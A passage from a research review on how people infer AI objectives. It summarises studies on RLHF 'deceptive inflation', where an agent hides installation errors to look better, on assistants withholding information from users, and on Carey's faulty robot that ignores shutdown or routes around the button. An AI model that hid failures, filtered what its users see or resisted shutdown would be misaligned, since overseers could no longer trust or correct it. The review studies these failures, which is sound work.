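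The table gives the average for each policy, along with the result when CUDA has only a 10% chance of installing and the evaluator is 90% sure that a silent log conceals a failure. (The figures apply the paper's formulas.)

| Policy after installing the drivers | True value, 50% chance | Apparent value, 50% suspicion | True value, 10% chance | Apparent value, 90% suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
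| Stop | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Try CUDA and log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Try CUDA and hide errors | 3.0 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

If trying CUDA has a 50% chance of success, the agent should try it and log any errors, but RLHF selects the policy that hides them. Lang and colleagues call this "deceptive inflation". It would not happen here if the evaluator were more than 5/6 sure that a silent log conceals a failure.

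If installing CUDA has a 10% chance of success, the agent should stop after installing the drivers. But the suspicious evaluator takes a log with no CUDA output as a sign that the agent hid an error, so RLHF selects an installation that will probably fail, with full logging, because the log shows that the agent hid nothing. Lang and colleagues call this "overjustification". They compare it to a student who spends a whole meeting describing last week's work to her supervisor and leaves no time to plan the next step. RLHF would not choose stopping at any level of suspicion, because trying CUDA and hiding errors produces either the same log as stopping or a visible success, so it always looks at least as good.

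Overjustification shows the risk of rewarding an AI for being easy to read. In this example, the agent tells the evaluator exactly what it did, and she ends up 3.5 points worse off. Lang and colleagues prove more generally that if events fully determine what the evaluator sees, and RLHF selects a policy that is not truly the best over one that is, the selected policy must show at least one of the two faults.

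The researchers respond by building the evaluator's limited view into the training method. If designers knew what she would believe after reading each log, they could interpret her ratings accordingly. The researchers tried this with a simulated evaluator in four cases where ordinary RLHF had chosen the wrong policy. The adapted method found the best policy in three, though the researchers attribute one of these successes to luck.

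The failure came in the case with a 50% chance of success. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors. An AI can therefore learn only the average value of the two kinds of success from the ratings, weighted by how likely the evaluator thinks each is. A reward function that greatly overvalues success with errors suppressed would fit her ratings perfectly, and an AI that learned it would keep suppressing errors.

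Lang and colleagues prove that when no such ambiguity remains, small mistakes about the evaluator's beliefs lead to only small mistakes about what she values. Designers would still have to find out what real evaluators believe, which may differ from person to person. The researchers suggest modelling what people expect about the few features that matter to them, because nobody forms beliefs about every detail of a complex system.

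### Why an aligned assistant may hide things

An assistance game removes the incentive to look good, because the AI earns the true reward. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) studies games in which each player sees only part of the situation. In one example, an assistant installs CUDA on a machine where logging is off, and the installation succeeds half the time. The human can then run an experiment, which earns 1 point if CUDA is there and loses 2 if it is not. Without a log, her best choice is to skip the experiment and earn nothing. With a log, she can run it only if the installation succeeded and earn half a point on average, so the assistant turns logging on.

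Even an assistant that shares the human's payoff may not show her everything. Emmons and colleagues say that an action interferes with observations if it gives the human less information than another action with the same effect on everything else. They find three reasons an assistant with exactly her objective might take such an action.

One reason for an assistant to withhold information is to communicate something only it knows. Suppose a human asks for a list of the available CUDA versions and installs one of them. The assistant knows which versions will work with her other software, but can tell her only by removing entries from the list. If six versions are available and two will work, she succeeds a third of the time when choosing at random from the full list, and every time if the assistant removes the other four.

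If she knows that the assistant removes incompatible versions, she learns more from the shorter list than from the full one. If she doesn't, she still chooses well but may wrongly believe that the missing versions are unavailable. Emmons and colleagues prove that if she knows the assistant's policy, she can keep her beliefs calibrated, so that events she thinks are 70% likely happen 70% of the time. The basic assistance game assumes she has this kind of knowledge.

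An assistant may also interfere to learn what she wants. In another example, she is choosing between two computers. She cares a lot about whether a computer is built around graphics chips or ordinary processors, and a little about the brand of processor. Both computers use ordinary processors, so her choice would reveal only which brand she prefers. The assistant can make one of them appear to have graphics chips, see which she picks, and use what it learns when it later chooses for her.

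She could instead reveal the strong preference through an agreed code, picking the first computer if she likes graphics chips and the second if she does not. Emmons and colleagues find this implausible, because she would have to ignore her preference between the computers in front of her. The assistant could ask her, but they point out that frequent questions would become a burden.

The remaining reason is that she makes mistakes. Suppose one of two settings for a command is worth nothing and the other is worth either 1 or 7 points, with equal probability. A full manual tells her which setting is better and by how much. A summary tells her only which is better, so she values the better setting at its average of 4 points. Under the noisy-rationality formula with β = 1, she scores about 3.93 points on average with the summary and about 3.86 with the manual. The difference is small, and it arises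 because people modeled this way make more mistakes when less is at stake, so it is weak evidence that an assistant should keep manuals from people.

Emmons and colleagues also simulated a human who had to choose one of five products after the assistant had hidden some of them. When the assistant had no private information, hiding any product lowered the payoff. When it knew something about two of the products and she chose almost at random, it did best by hiding four of the five, effectively making the choice for her. As her choices became more reliable, hiding that many removed too much of her information.

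Emmons and colleagues respond to the first two problems by letting the players talk. If messages are free and both sides understand them, at least one optimal pair of strategies involves no interference for either reason. They doubt that a text channel would fully solve the problem in practice, because reading takes effort and people and AI systems sometimes misunderstand each other. They also suggest that assistants could disclose when they have hidden something and let the user override that decision. This would help a person who discovers that her assistant has been filtering what she sees, since she cannot tell from the filtering alone whether its objective differs from hers.

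### Robots with no reason to accept correction

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) argued that an AI that is unsure what a person wants will let her switch it off, because her decision is evidence about her objective. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, replied that this depends on the AI having a correct model of what she might want.

Carey's example is a game in which a robot can take a risky action worth 2 − 52θ or a safe one worth 1. The parameter θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. The human knows θ and recommends an action. A working robot infers θ from her advice and chooses the better action. But in one case in ten, a programmer has made a sign error, and the robot assigns the risky action a value of 2 + 52θ.

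The faulty robot takes the risky action whatever she recommends, because it expects at least 2 points under either value of θ. If she convinces it that θ is 1, it expects 54 points, so accurate teaching makes it more confident in the wrong action. Even if she gives perfect advice, the game is worth about −1.05 on average. (This follows from Carey's figures: 0.9 × 1.5 for the working robot and 0.1 × −24 for the faulty one.)

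A shutdown button does not help if the robot decides whether to obey it. The faulty robot still expects to earn more by continuing, so it ignores the instruction. A wrong prior has the same effect. If the robot had the right formula but considered θ = 1 impossible, it would expect 2 points from the risky action, and no advice could change that.

This is a deeper failure than the inference ceiling that Lazarski and Fisac describe. Their literal robot has the human's true goal among its hypotheses, but her best action does not single it out. Carey's robot with the sign error can learn θ perfectly and still do the wrong thing because none of its hypotheses contains the true reward, so interpreting the human's advice pragmatically would not help it.

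One reply is to make the robot's hypotheses richer and have it check them. Under a proposal that Carey attributes to Milli and co-workers, the robot follows the human's instructions for a trial period and tests whether its model predicts them. If the model predicts badly, the robot defers to her from then on. Carey gives a case that the test would miss. Suppose a robot cannot distinguish a good action from a bad one and records both as the same action. The human always chooses the good one, so the robot predicts her perfectly, but after the trial period it performs the bad one every time.

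A second reply is to preserve the robot's uncertainty. Benavoli and colleagues show that, in their model, deferring to a human who sometimes makes mistakes can be the robot's best choice only if it is uncertain about her utility. In 1,000 simulations, a robot that relied on a single best estimate never deferred, whereas robots that kept track of their uncertainty sometimes did. But Carey's faulty robot was uncertain about θ and still ignored the human. To be safe against every such error, it would have to be uncertain about everything that might matter, and he considers that calculation intractable.

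Carey would prefer a small shutdown module, simple enough for engineers to verify, that works even when the rest of the system contains serious errors. In his example, forcing the robot to obey the shutdown instruction makes a positive average payoff possible. If the human always recommends the safe action and shuts the robot down when it does something else, the average is 0.9.

The module works only if the robot cannot avoid it. In another version of the game, the faulty robot can take a route where the button is unavailable, and does. Rewarding the robot for shutting down makes working robots shut down too. A reward equal to what it would have received by continuing removes the incentive to resist, but the robot will still avoid the button if the detour brings even a slight gain. Benavoli and colleagues propose giving the shutdown instruction absolute priority, so that no amount of success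 at the task could justify disobeying it. Engineers would still have to implement that priority correctly in a system that may contain other mistakes.

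## Do people infer an AI's objective as the AI expects?

A shutdown instruction helps only if someone realizes in time that it is needed. That requires knowing what the AI is pursuing, which people often have to infer from its behavior. The AI can choose what to show them, but it must then predict what they will conclude. If it predicts wrongly, they may end up worse informed than if they had seen nothing.

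Most tests of legible motion asked people to identify one goal from two or three. An objective that trades off several considerations is harder to infer, and several groups have tested how people do so.

### Choosing examples for a modelled viewer

In *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, Huang, Held and colleagues (2017) reversed the roles in inverse reinforcement learning, so that the person infers the objective from the machine's behaviour. They wanted people to learn a simulated car's driving style well enough to predict how it would drive in new traffic. The car's reward is a weighted sum of five features: closeness to another car, acceleration, change from its starting speed, turning, and distance from its goal. They modelled viewers as knowing the features but not the weights, θ*.

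The car always drives as well as it can by its own reward function, so it never exaggerates its motion as a legible robot arm does. It only chooses which situations people see it in. On an empty road, almost any reward weights produce the same steady driving. When the car needs to move into a lane that another car occupies, it must either speed up and cut in or brake and merge behind, and its choice shows how it weighs safety against efficiency.

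The modelled viewer updates her belief by Bayes' rule after each path, and the car looks for the situations that make her belief in θ* as strong as possible. The car's choice of situations therefore depends on P(ξ | θ), the probability she would assign to a path ξ if θ were the car's objective.

An exact viewer sets this to 1 if no other path would score higher under θ, and to 0 otherwise. She therefore rules out an objective as soon as the car does anything slightly less than perfect by its standard. Real people can't judge this so finely, so Huang and colleagues also modelled approximate viewers. These compare the path they saw with the best path under θ and measure the distance d between them in one of three ways:

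- Reward: how many points the observed path would lose under θ.
- Physical distance: how far apart the two paths are on average.
- Strategy: zero if both paths use the same manoeuvre, such as merging behind, and infinite if they do not.

The viewer can then rule out θ when the distance d exceeds a threshold τ, or multiply the probability of θ by exp(−λ·d), which shrinks as d grows. To see how the choice of distance measure matters, suppose the car cuts in 6 metres ahead of another car.

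| Candidate objective | Best path under it | Points the observed path would lose | Average distance between paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true one | Cut in 6 m ahead | 0 | 0 m |
| Slightly more cautious | Cut in 8 m ahead | 0.1 | 1 m |
| Much more cautious | Brake and merge behind | 0.3 | 15 m |

The exact viewer keeps only the true objective. A viewer who overlooks losses of up to 0.5 points keeps all three objectives. A viewer who overlooks differences of up to 2 metres, or who notices only the manoeuvre, rules out just the much more cautious objective.

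The graded viewer who measures distance by reward follows the noisy-rationality formula. The mathematics of legible motion assumes the same observer.

To build a lesson, the program tries the available situations, adds the one that most increases the modelled viewer's belief in θ*, and repeats. It stops after ten examples or when no further example helps. For all-or-nothing viewers who start with a uniform prior, this greedy method comes close to the best possible set, because an example rules out the same objectives whenever it appears, so adding it later never helps more than adding it earlier.

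Huang and colleagues chose the values of τ and λ that made the program show the most distinct examples, rather than fitting them to human data. They reasoned that people can learn but need more than one or two examples. The approximate viewers are therefore guesses about the form of people's errors and include no measurement of their size.

### What people learned from the car

In the main study, each group saw lessons designed for either the exact viewer or one of five approximate viewers. There are five because the graded and all-or-nothing rules coincide when distance is measured by strategy. For each of six new situations, participants then picked the car's path from four options and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. The rating counted as negative if the answer was wrong. Of 191 participants, 161 remained after the researchers excluded those who failed an attention check.

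The lesson designed for an all-or-nothing viewer who compares physical paths worked best. It beat the lesson for an exact viewer (p = 0.025), but lessons for most of the other approximate viewers did little better than the exact one. The researchers singled out this model because it had scored highest, and a standard correction for five comparisons would require a p-value below 0.01. Measuring distance by reward gave the worst results, though the differences between the three measures were only marginally significant (p = 0.07). If that ordering holds up, it is a problem for legible motion, because its observer model belongs to the reward-based family.

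Showing more examples did not help by itself. The number of examples in a lesson had almost no correlation with how well people did (r = 0.03).

A designer could instead let people watch the car in whatever traffic it meets. To test this alternative, another 28 people saw eight random situations. The best calculated lesson scored higher than the random one, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.23), and the exact viewer's lesson seemed to do worse than the random one.

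Huang and colleagues found that people did well on a manoeuvre if they had seen an example of it. If they had seen only the opposite manoeuvre, they did worse than people who had seen neither. For example, people who had seen the car cut in but never hold back tended to think it would always cut in. The researchers then scored each lesson by how many examples it included of the manoeuvre in question. If it included none, they counted the examples of the opposite manoeuvre and made that number negative. This score correlated strongly with performance (r = 0.83), although they devised it after seeing the results.

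They then changed the program so that once further examples stopped helping the modelled viewer, it added examples of any manoeuvre still missing. Another 53 people saw either this lesson or a random one that also covered every manoeuvre. The calculated lesson with full coverage beat the original random examples (p = 0.049), whereas random examples with full coverage did not (p = 0.159). The evidence that coverage itself helps is weaker. The paper reports p = 0.07 for its overall effect, but the accompanying F statistic, 1.82, would correspond to about p = 0.18.

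All these lessons taught a single objective, in which the car put little weight on keeping its distance. It is unknown whether such lessons could teach a cautious car's driving style equally well.

### Why one example can be worse than none

The program showed the exact viewer just one situation, in which every candidate objective led to a slightly different best path, so the precise curve of the car identified θ*. From θ*, an exact viewer can work out when the car would merge behind instead, so she would learn nothing from a second example. A person watching the same clip sees the car cut in but doesn't pick up the precise curve that identifies θ*.

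Suppose she treats the program's examples as typical, although it picked them because they were informative, and estimates how the car behaves by counting them. She follows a common rule for learning from small samples, which adds one imaginary case of each kind to the real ones, so she starts by giving each manoeuvre a probability of 1/2. After one example of cutting in, she expects the car to cut in with probability 2/3, and after three with probability 4/5. In a test where the car merges behind, her probability for the right answer falls from 1/2 to 1/3 and then to 1/5. This calculation illustrates the failure and is not a model that Huang and colleagues fitted.

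People must have done more than count examples. One example of each manoeuvre would bring someone who only counted back to 1/2, yet the lesson with full coverage gave the best results. People presumably also noticed which traffic went with which manoeuvre, or learned to recognise the car's version of each.

She could also make the same mistake because she believes the car is trying to teach her. She may reason that a good teacher would have shown her a merge behind if the car ever did one. In Shafto and colleagues' experiment with lines of different lengths, people generalised more narrowly when they thought a teacher had chosen the examples. The driving study cannot distinguish a pragmatic viewer, who reads meaning into omissions, from a literal viewer, who counts examples, because both would give the same wrong answers. But the pragmatic viewer would stop making the mistake if the car told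 her that its examples were not a complete list, whereas the literal viewer would still need to see the missing case.

### People who copy instead of inferring

Huang and colleagues suggest that some people may not infer an objective and may instead learn what the car does in each kind of situation. Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019) tested this possibility in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*. They built policy summaries, which are small sets of examples meant to convey how an AI behaves overall, for two kinds of reader. One infers rewards from the examples and uses them to plan, and the other finds the most similar example and copies its action.

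They used two tasks. In one, an agent crosses a grid of tiles whose colours carry different rewards. In the other, a program treats simulated HIV patients by choosing among four treatments based on six blood measurements, with the disease and drugs disguised. Each of 147 people studied one summary and predicted what the AI would do in nine new cases. The table compares their accuracy with that of programs that follow each way of reading perfectly.

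| Task | Summary designed for | Program that copies | Program that infers rewards | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIV treatment | Copying | 67% | 33% | 45% |
| HIV treatment | Inferring rewards | 33% | 78% | 33% |
| Grid | Copying | 78% | 22% | 38% |
| Grid | Inferring rewards | 11% | 100% | 37% |

Guessing would give 25% on the HIV task and 20% on the grid, so a summary written for the wrong program sometimes led to worse results than guessing. The same kind of mismatch hurt people's performance on the HIV task, where they did significantly better with the summary designed for copying. On that task, 78% described comparing new patients with the examples, and only one person described anything like inferring the purpose of a treatment.

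On the grid, the type of summary made no difference. About 27% of participants described inferring what the agent wanted, 15% described copying, and the rest were too vague to classify. Those who described inferring got 66% right, compared with 27% for those who described copying. Lage and colleagues suggest that people copy when a task is unfamiliar. If so, an AI that assumes everyone reasons about its objective would be most mistaken when its users face something unfamiliar, such as a treatment they have never seen before.

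### Testing the viewer and adapting the lesson

If viewers differ this much, the AI could check what each person has understood instead of relying on one model for everyone. Lee, Admoni and Simmons worked towards this over several studies. In *Machine Teaching for Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021), they found that people learned a robot's behaviour better when the examples were simple and made patterns easy to discover.

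*Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Admoni and Simmons, 2022) then took account of what the viewer already expects. In its example, a delivery robot loses 1 point for each move and 3 for driving through mud. The robot first makes a two-move detour around some mud, which shows that driving through mud loses at least as many points as two moves. A viewer might now expect it to avoid mud however long the detour. The robot therefore shows her a place where the detour would take four moves, and drives through the mud instead.

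Standard methods would miss the value of this second example. They compare the robot's path with paths that change one action and then continue optimally, such as avoiding the mud at first and driving into it later. No reward function in this task would justify such a path, so a person is unlikely to have it in mind. The 2022 method samples objectives the viewer might still believe, works out what each would lead her to expect, and picks the example that rules out the most. People taught this way did better on difficult tests but worse on easy ones. The researchers later suggested that the lessons had moved too quickly past the early material.

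The next system from Lee, Simmons and Admoni, in *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency* (2024), tests what the viewer has learned from its examples. It represents her beliefs as a set of possible reward functions, each with a weight. An example lowers the weight of the functions that conflict with it, and the worse the conflict, the more the weight drops. Her test answers update the same set, so the system can correct its estimate when she has not learned something it had counted as learned. If she gets a test wrong, the robot shows her the right answer, gives another example aimed at that mistake and tests her again.

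The researchers compared three groups of 68 people on two games, the delivery task and a harder one in which the robot can pick up a skateboard to reduce the penalty for moving. All groups had the same median number of examples and tests combined. Regret here is how much less reward a person's predicted path would earn than the robot's own path.

| Teaching | Average regret |
|---|---|
| Examples only | 0.42 |
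| Examples, tests and correct answers | 0.29 |
| The same, with further examples and tests after mistakes | 0.24 |

The full method reduced regret by 43% compared with examples alone (p = 0.027), mostly because of the skateboard game. The middle group did not differ significantly from either of the others. On these averages, nearly three quarters of the improvement appeared with a fixed set of tests and answers, which also gave people practice at the kind of question they would face at the end. The study therefore provides stronger support for testing people than for tailoring the lesson to each of them.

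People were poor judges of what they had learned. Their ratings of how well they understood the robot did not differ detectably between the three groups (p = 0.41). An AI that only asked its users whether they understood it could have missed the improvement.

In *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, Narayan (2025) reused the two games to examine people's mistakes more closely. On some tests in the 2024 study, most of the wrong answers gave the same path. Other mistakes came from a shared misjudgement, such as treating the penalty for mud as smaller than the penalty for two moves. These patterns suggest common misunderstandings more than scattered slips. That is encouraging for a designer, because a robot can anticipate a common misunderstanding.

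Narayan had some participants explain their predictions and others correct one of these typical mistakes, while a control group only made predictions. The groups did not differ significantly, either immediately (39 people) or a day or so later (the 30 who returned). The explaining and correcting groups improved slightly over that time and the control group got slightly worse, but chance could easily explain this, so the data do not establish the thesis's claim that the two methods improve retention.

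Of the 25 people who wrote explanations, 15 reasoned mainly about rewards and costs, and those 15 tended to predict the robot better. Only two mainly copied earlier examples. Lage and colleagues found nearly the opposite on the HIV task. However, Narayan's participants were following a curriculum built for people who infer rewards, and she acknowledges that people who naturally think that way may simply be better at these games.

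### Deciding when to take over

Often a user doesn't need to predict everything an AI will do. She needs to know when to step in. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, proposed showing her the moments when the choice of action matters most. On an empty motorway, a self-driving car can drift a little without consequence, but when the car in front brakes hard it must slow down at once. They call a state s critical if the AI's best action there is worth much more than an average one:

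max Q(s, a) − average Q(s, a) > t

Q is the AI's estimate of an action's value, and t is a threshold. The list therefore shows what the AI considers important, and the user can treat a mistake in it as a warning. If the list omits stopping at red lights, she should be ready to take over at red lights.

In the first study, 72 people judged programs that played Pong, a simple game in which a paddle returns a ball. Some people saw a correct set of critical states, others saw a set with a fault, and one group heard only that the program won 95% of its games. When the set showed the paddle making a wrong move, trust fell sharply. When an important state was missing, people's ratings of the program did not fall, although the gap implied that the program would probably miss balls coming from above. They were slightly more inclined to take control, but the evidence for this was weak (p = 0.11).

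To notice a missing state, the user has to think of a situation that nobody has shown her. People who saw the program play well in one place seem to have assumed it would play well elsewhere, much as people who saw the car cut in assumed it always would. But people also sometimes trusted the program too little, since almost half of those who saw a correct set still chose to take control at a critical moment that the program could handle.

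The second study used two neural networks that drove a simulated car. The better one crashed about once every 700 time steps. The worse one crashed about once every 640 and also failed in a few simple situations. Sixty people saw either ten critical states from each network, a one-minute drive by each, or each network's behaviour at random moments. Only those who had seen critical states were significantly more inclined to take control from the worse driver (p = 0.001). They also tended to rate the worse driver as less trustworthy, but that difference was not significant.

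In the same data, people who had seen critical states were less inclined to take control from either network than people in the other two groups, even though the seven dangerous moments they judged included some that the worse network could not handle. Huang and colleagues count this higher trust as a benefit. It may be one for the better network, but with the worse network it could mean that people fail to step in when they should.

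### Separating the errors

Some people attend to the wrong features. A few of Lage and colleagues' participants explained the grid agent's behaviour by its position, and one thought it was "trying to get to the center of the screen", even though they had been told in the instructions that only tile colour mattered. Lessons chosen using a model that includes only the right features cannot account for this mistake.

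The remark about the centre of the screen may also come from mistaking chance for a signal, since the grid's layout was random and any pattern in the agent's position arose by chance in the examples. None of these studies tested that error directly. The driving networks from the 2018 study would suit such a test, because their training encouraged them to act at random wherever the choice made little difference. A user who sees such a car drift left on an empty road may conclude that it prefers the left lane.

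These errors call for different remedies, and an experiment could tell them apart by the wrong predictions that each produces.

| Error | Nearest evidence | Prediction that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Using the wrong features | Screen position in Lage and colleagues' grid | Changes when an irrelevant feature changes |
| Over-generalising | One-sided lessons in Huang and colleagues' driving study | Repeats the manoeuvre shown where the objective calls for the other |
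| Over-trusting | Missing critical states in Huang and colleagues' Pong study | Leaves the AI in control in a situation where it will fail |
| Taking chance for a signal | Only indirect, from the same grid | Expects a random movement to happen again |

Participants would learn the objectives of several AIs, some cautious and some not, from examples that contain these traps. Different groups would see random examples, examples chosen for a viewer who makes exact inferences, or examples chosen for a viewer model fitted to earlier participants. Another group would take tests and receive adapted lessons, while a matching group would get the same amount of practice without adaptation. Half of each group would learn how the examples were chosen, which would help distinguish people who count examples from people who draw conclusions from what is missing. Participants should draw the path they expect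 the AI to take, since choosing from four options would hide most of the errors they could make.

The experiment would need more participants than the ones so far. Judging by the p-value and groups of about 27 people, the car's best lesson outperformed random examples by roughly half a standard deviation. Detecting an effect of that size 80% of the time takes about 55 people per group.

The most telling test would be to fit a viewer model to one group on one task and see whether it predicts the particular mistakes of new people on another task. If it does, an AI can calculate in advance what to show people to make its behaviour legible. If people interpret behaviour differently depending on the task, as they did between the grid and the HIV patients, the AI will have to keep testing each user to find out what she has concluded.

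## Do people and AI systems settle on the same signals?

A person and an AI can each reason well about the other and still fail because they attach different meanings to the same signal. In an example from Fisac and colleagues, a person presses a blue or red button, and a robot then picks up a blue or red object. Suppose the buttons have no other effect, the person wants each object equally often, and the team scores a point when the robot picks up the one she wants. She can always press the button that matches the object she wants, or always press the other one. The robot can also interpret the buttons either way.

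| Average score | Robot takes blue to mean blue | Robot takes blue to mean red |
|---|---|---|
| She presses blue when she wants blue | 1 | 0 |
| She presses blue when she wants red | 0 | 1 |

The matched pair and the crossed pair are both equilibria, since neither player can gain by changing alone. Each is a convention, a shared pairing of signals with meanings that could have been different. But if the two players follow different conventions, the robot picks up the wrong object every time, even though both players want the same thing and each acts optimally for the partner it expects.

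In another equilibrium, she presses at random and the robot ignores the buttons and guesses. They then score half a point on average, which is more than they score when they follow incompatible conventions.

### What makes one pairing stand out

Most people would press blue for blue. Fisac and colleagues explain this with the economist Thomas Schelling's idea of a focal point, a solution that people converge on because it stands out. In a well-known example, two friends who have lost each other in New York must each guess where the other will go. Many places would work equally well if both went there, so they look for one that stands out.

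The equations for teachers and learners do not include salience, so they would give the same answers if the buttons were two shades of grey. Fisac and colleagues expect that robots will need to account for focal points to work well with people.

Lazarski and Fisac suggest that the literal human can make one equilibrium stand out. In their block game, placing a block on top suits only one of the two goals, even for a literal human, who ignores the robot. This asymmetry determines which goal each placement comes to signal. Players who build their reasoning up from the same literal human will therefore reach the same code without discussing it.

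Starting from a literal human does not settle what the buttons mean, because pressing a button achieves nothing by itself. A literal human therefore presses at random, a robot that expects this learns nothing from her press, and a teacher who anticipates that robot has no reason to prefer either button. Adding more levels of reasoning does not change this. If pressing the blue button also nudged the blue object slightly towards her, however, a literal human who wanted blue might press it 60% of the time, and likewise for red. The robot would then pick up the blue object after a blue press, and a teacher who foresaw this would always press blue when she wanted blue. Starting from a literal human therefore selects a convention only when the actions already differ in their effects on the task.

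### Partners who train only with each other

In self-play, the standard way to train cooperating AI agents, a team practises together until it scores well. *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (Cui, Hu and colleagues, 2022) calls the arbitrary conventions that result "handshakes". The buttons could produce one if an agent happened to press blue slightly more often when it wanted red. Its partner would gain by picking up red after blue, which would give the first agent a reason to press blue for red more often still. Another training run might settle on the opposite code. Both codes earn full marks with a partner who shares them, so the training score doesn't show that agents from the two runs would misread each other.

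Researchers have studied this mostly in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. Players give each other hints about colours and numbers and try to build five stacks of cards in order, for a maximum of 25 points. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives an example in which agents learn to hint "blue" to mean "play your leftmost card", while a new partner would take it to mean that some of her cards are blue.

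*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) proposes a method to help agents cooperate with a new partner on the first attempt. In its example, two strangers each pull one of ten levers and score only if they pull the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Self-play agents agree on one of the nine during training, but agents from different runs usually agree on different ones. Strangers who pick at random among the nine match one time in nine on average, for an expected score of 0.11 points. If they both choose the tenth lever, they score 0.9, and they can do this without prior agreement because it is the only lever they can both single out.

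Other-play finds that lever by scrambling whatever the game leaves arbitrary. Let J be the team's expected score, π¹ and π² the two players' strategies, and φ a relabelling that leaves the game unchanged, such as swapping two of the 1-point levers. Training looks for the strategies that maximise

E[J(π¹, φ(π²))]

where the average runs over all such relabellings. A strategy that relies on a private name for a lever scores badly once training has shuffled the partner's names.

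In Hanabi, the relabellings are permutations of the card colours. The table gives average scores for agents paired with their training partners and with agents from other runs of the same method. The "extra task" trains an agent to predict which of its cards it can play.

| Training method | With training partner | With agents from other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
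| Self-play with extra task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Self-play with extra task and other-play | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Twenty members of a board game club then played one game with an other-play agent and one with a leading self-play agent, without being told anything about either. They averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. The result favours other-play, but it also shows the limits of testing AI agents on each other. The self-play agent had averaged 20.99 points with agents that differed from it only in their random starting point, but less than half that with people.

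Other-play also leaves some private codes in place. One agent used every colour hint to mean "play your fifth card", a convention that survives any reshuffling of the colours. *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) addresses this by changing what an agent infers from its partner's past moves. At each step, the agent assumes that all earlier moves came from a player acting at random, but that everyone will play well from now on. If it is told that a card is green, it learns only that the card is green, because a random player would have had no reason to choose that hint. The agent can still give helpful hints, because it expects its partner to make good use of the facts they contain.

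Hu and colleagues prove that this procedure has a single solution for a given starting player and level of randomness in the agent's choices, so in principle separate training runs arrive at the same strategy. In Hanabi, an agent trained this way scored 20.92 without any conventions, about three points below the best agents playing with their own training partners. The procedure can be repeated with the resulting strategy in place of the random player, and each repetition adds a layer of inference. For example, if a partner avoids a move that looks good, the agent infers that the partner knows a reason not to make it. These later versions cooperated better with a program that imitates human players.

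Cui and colleagues got competitive results by building agents in levels, each responding to the one below, and training all the levels at once. The other-play researchers had tried reasoning in levels two years earlier without success. A successor to other-play, *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025), learns which changes to a strategy should count as equivalent, including some that go beyond relabelling. Five Hanabi agents trained with 11 of these learned changes averaged 23.59 points when a learned change was applied to one partner. That score shows that requiring compatibility lowers performance only slightly, but it does not measure play with strangers.

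Neither method would lead an agent to press the blue button for the blue object. If the designer specifies in other-play that the buttons are interchangeable, training shuffles them and the agents learn to ignore them. If the designer allows only swaps that recolour buttons and objects together, the matched and crossed codes both remain possible, and the choice between them is left to chance. Off-belief learning starts from a player who presses at random, so the buttons never acquire a meaning. These conclusions come from applying the two methods to the example. Hu and colleagues exclude shared labels on purpose, because they want agents that can coordinate using only the structure of the game. As a result, the agents can't use the matching colours to coordinate, as a person who sees them could.

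### What people assume about the learner

Even if both sides share a convention, a teacher still has to judge what the learner believes. Aboody and co-authors (2023) studied adults teaching something they knew to people who did not. The teachers were confident that they had succeeded, but the learners often failed to understand. A computational model of teaching showed that the teachers' examples were highly informative for a learner considering only a few possible explanations, but the real learners were considering many more.

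A second experiment confirmed that people who know the answer expect others to consider mostly ideas close to it. In a third, new learners who were given the narrower set of possibilities that the teachers had imagined learned significantly more from the same examples. The adults had chosen sensible examples for learners who would consider fewer possibilities than the original learners did.

This kind of mistake could mislead a pragmatic robot more than a literal one. As an invented example, suppose a robot knows that a person may walk on the dry part of a lawn but is unsure about the damp part. She thinks the robot is unsure whether the lawn is allowed at all, so she sees no reason to prefer either part and happens to cross the dry one. A literal robot that starts with even odds lowers its belief that the damp part is allowed to 1/3. A pragmatic robot correctly assumes that she is teaching,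 but wrongly assumes she knows it is unsure only about the damp part. It infers that she would have crossed the damp part if that were allowed, and lowers its belief to zero.

*Communication in Action* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes planning to change the world from planning to change what an observer believes. Someone giving a demonstration does both at once. The paper also uses the difference between literal and pragmatic interpretation to explain how infants and children imitate adults. A robot can use this account to try to work out which of a person's movements were meant for it, but it still needs to know what that person thinks the robot believes.

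Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025), in *More Than Irrational*, try to infer people's mistaken beliefs from their actions. Someone who has forgotten where she left her phone may search several unlikely places, and each choice makes sense given what she remembers. Their program keeps many guesses about how quickly her memory fades. For each guess, it simulates what she might remember and predicts what she would do. It then gives more weight to the guesses that predict her real actions.

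The simulated user had to look at an object in one room, remember it, and walk to the matching end of a T-shaped corridor. The program recovered the user's memory limit from fewer than 100 steps. An assistant could use such an estimate to decide whether the user needs only a reminder or has to be told which way to go. However, the program was given the user's task and the general form of the forgetting, and no real users took part. It also tracked the user's beliefs about the corridor, whereas helping with teaching would require tracking the user's beliefs about the assistant, which can't be checked against a map.

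### Training against a model built from people

Laidlaw and colleagues avoided private conventions in their Minecraft game by training the assistant with a fixed model of a human. Because the model does not learn, it cannot develop new conventions with the assistant, so the assistant has to adapt to what the model already does. How well this training prepares the assistant to work with real people depends on how closely the model behaves like them.

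They recorded five people building houses in 18 sessions. In half of the sessions the person built alone, and in the other half an experienced player helped. They used these recordings and the rules of the game to build eight models. Two simply tried to score well, and one of those approximated noisy rationality. Three imitated the recorded players, and three combined imitation with planning ahead. The table compares four of the models with people building alone. A lower prediction error means the model gave higher probability to the moves people made.

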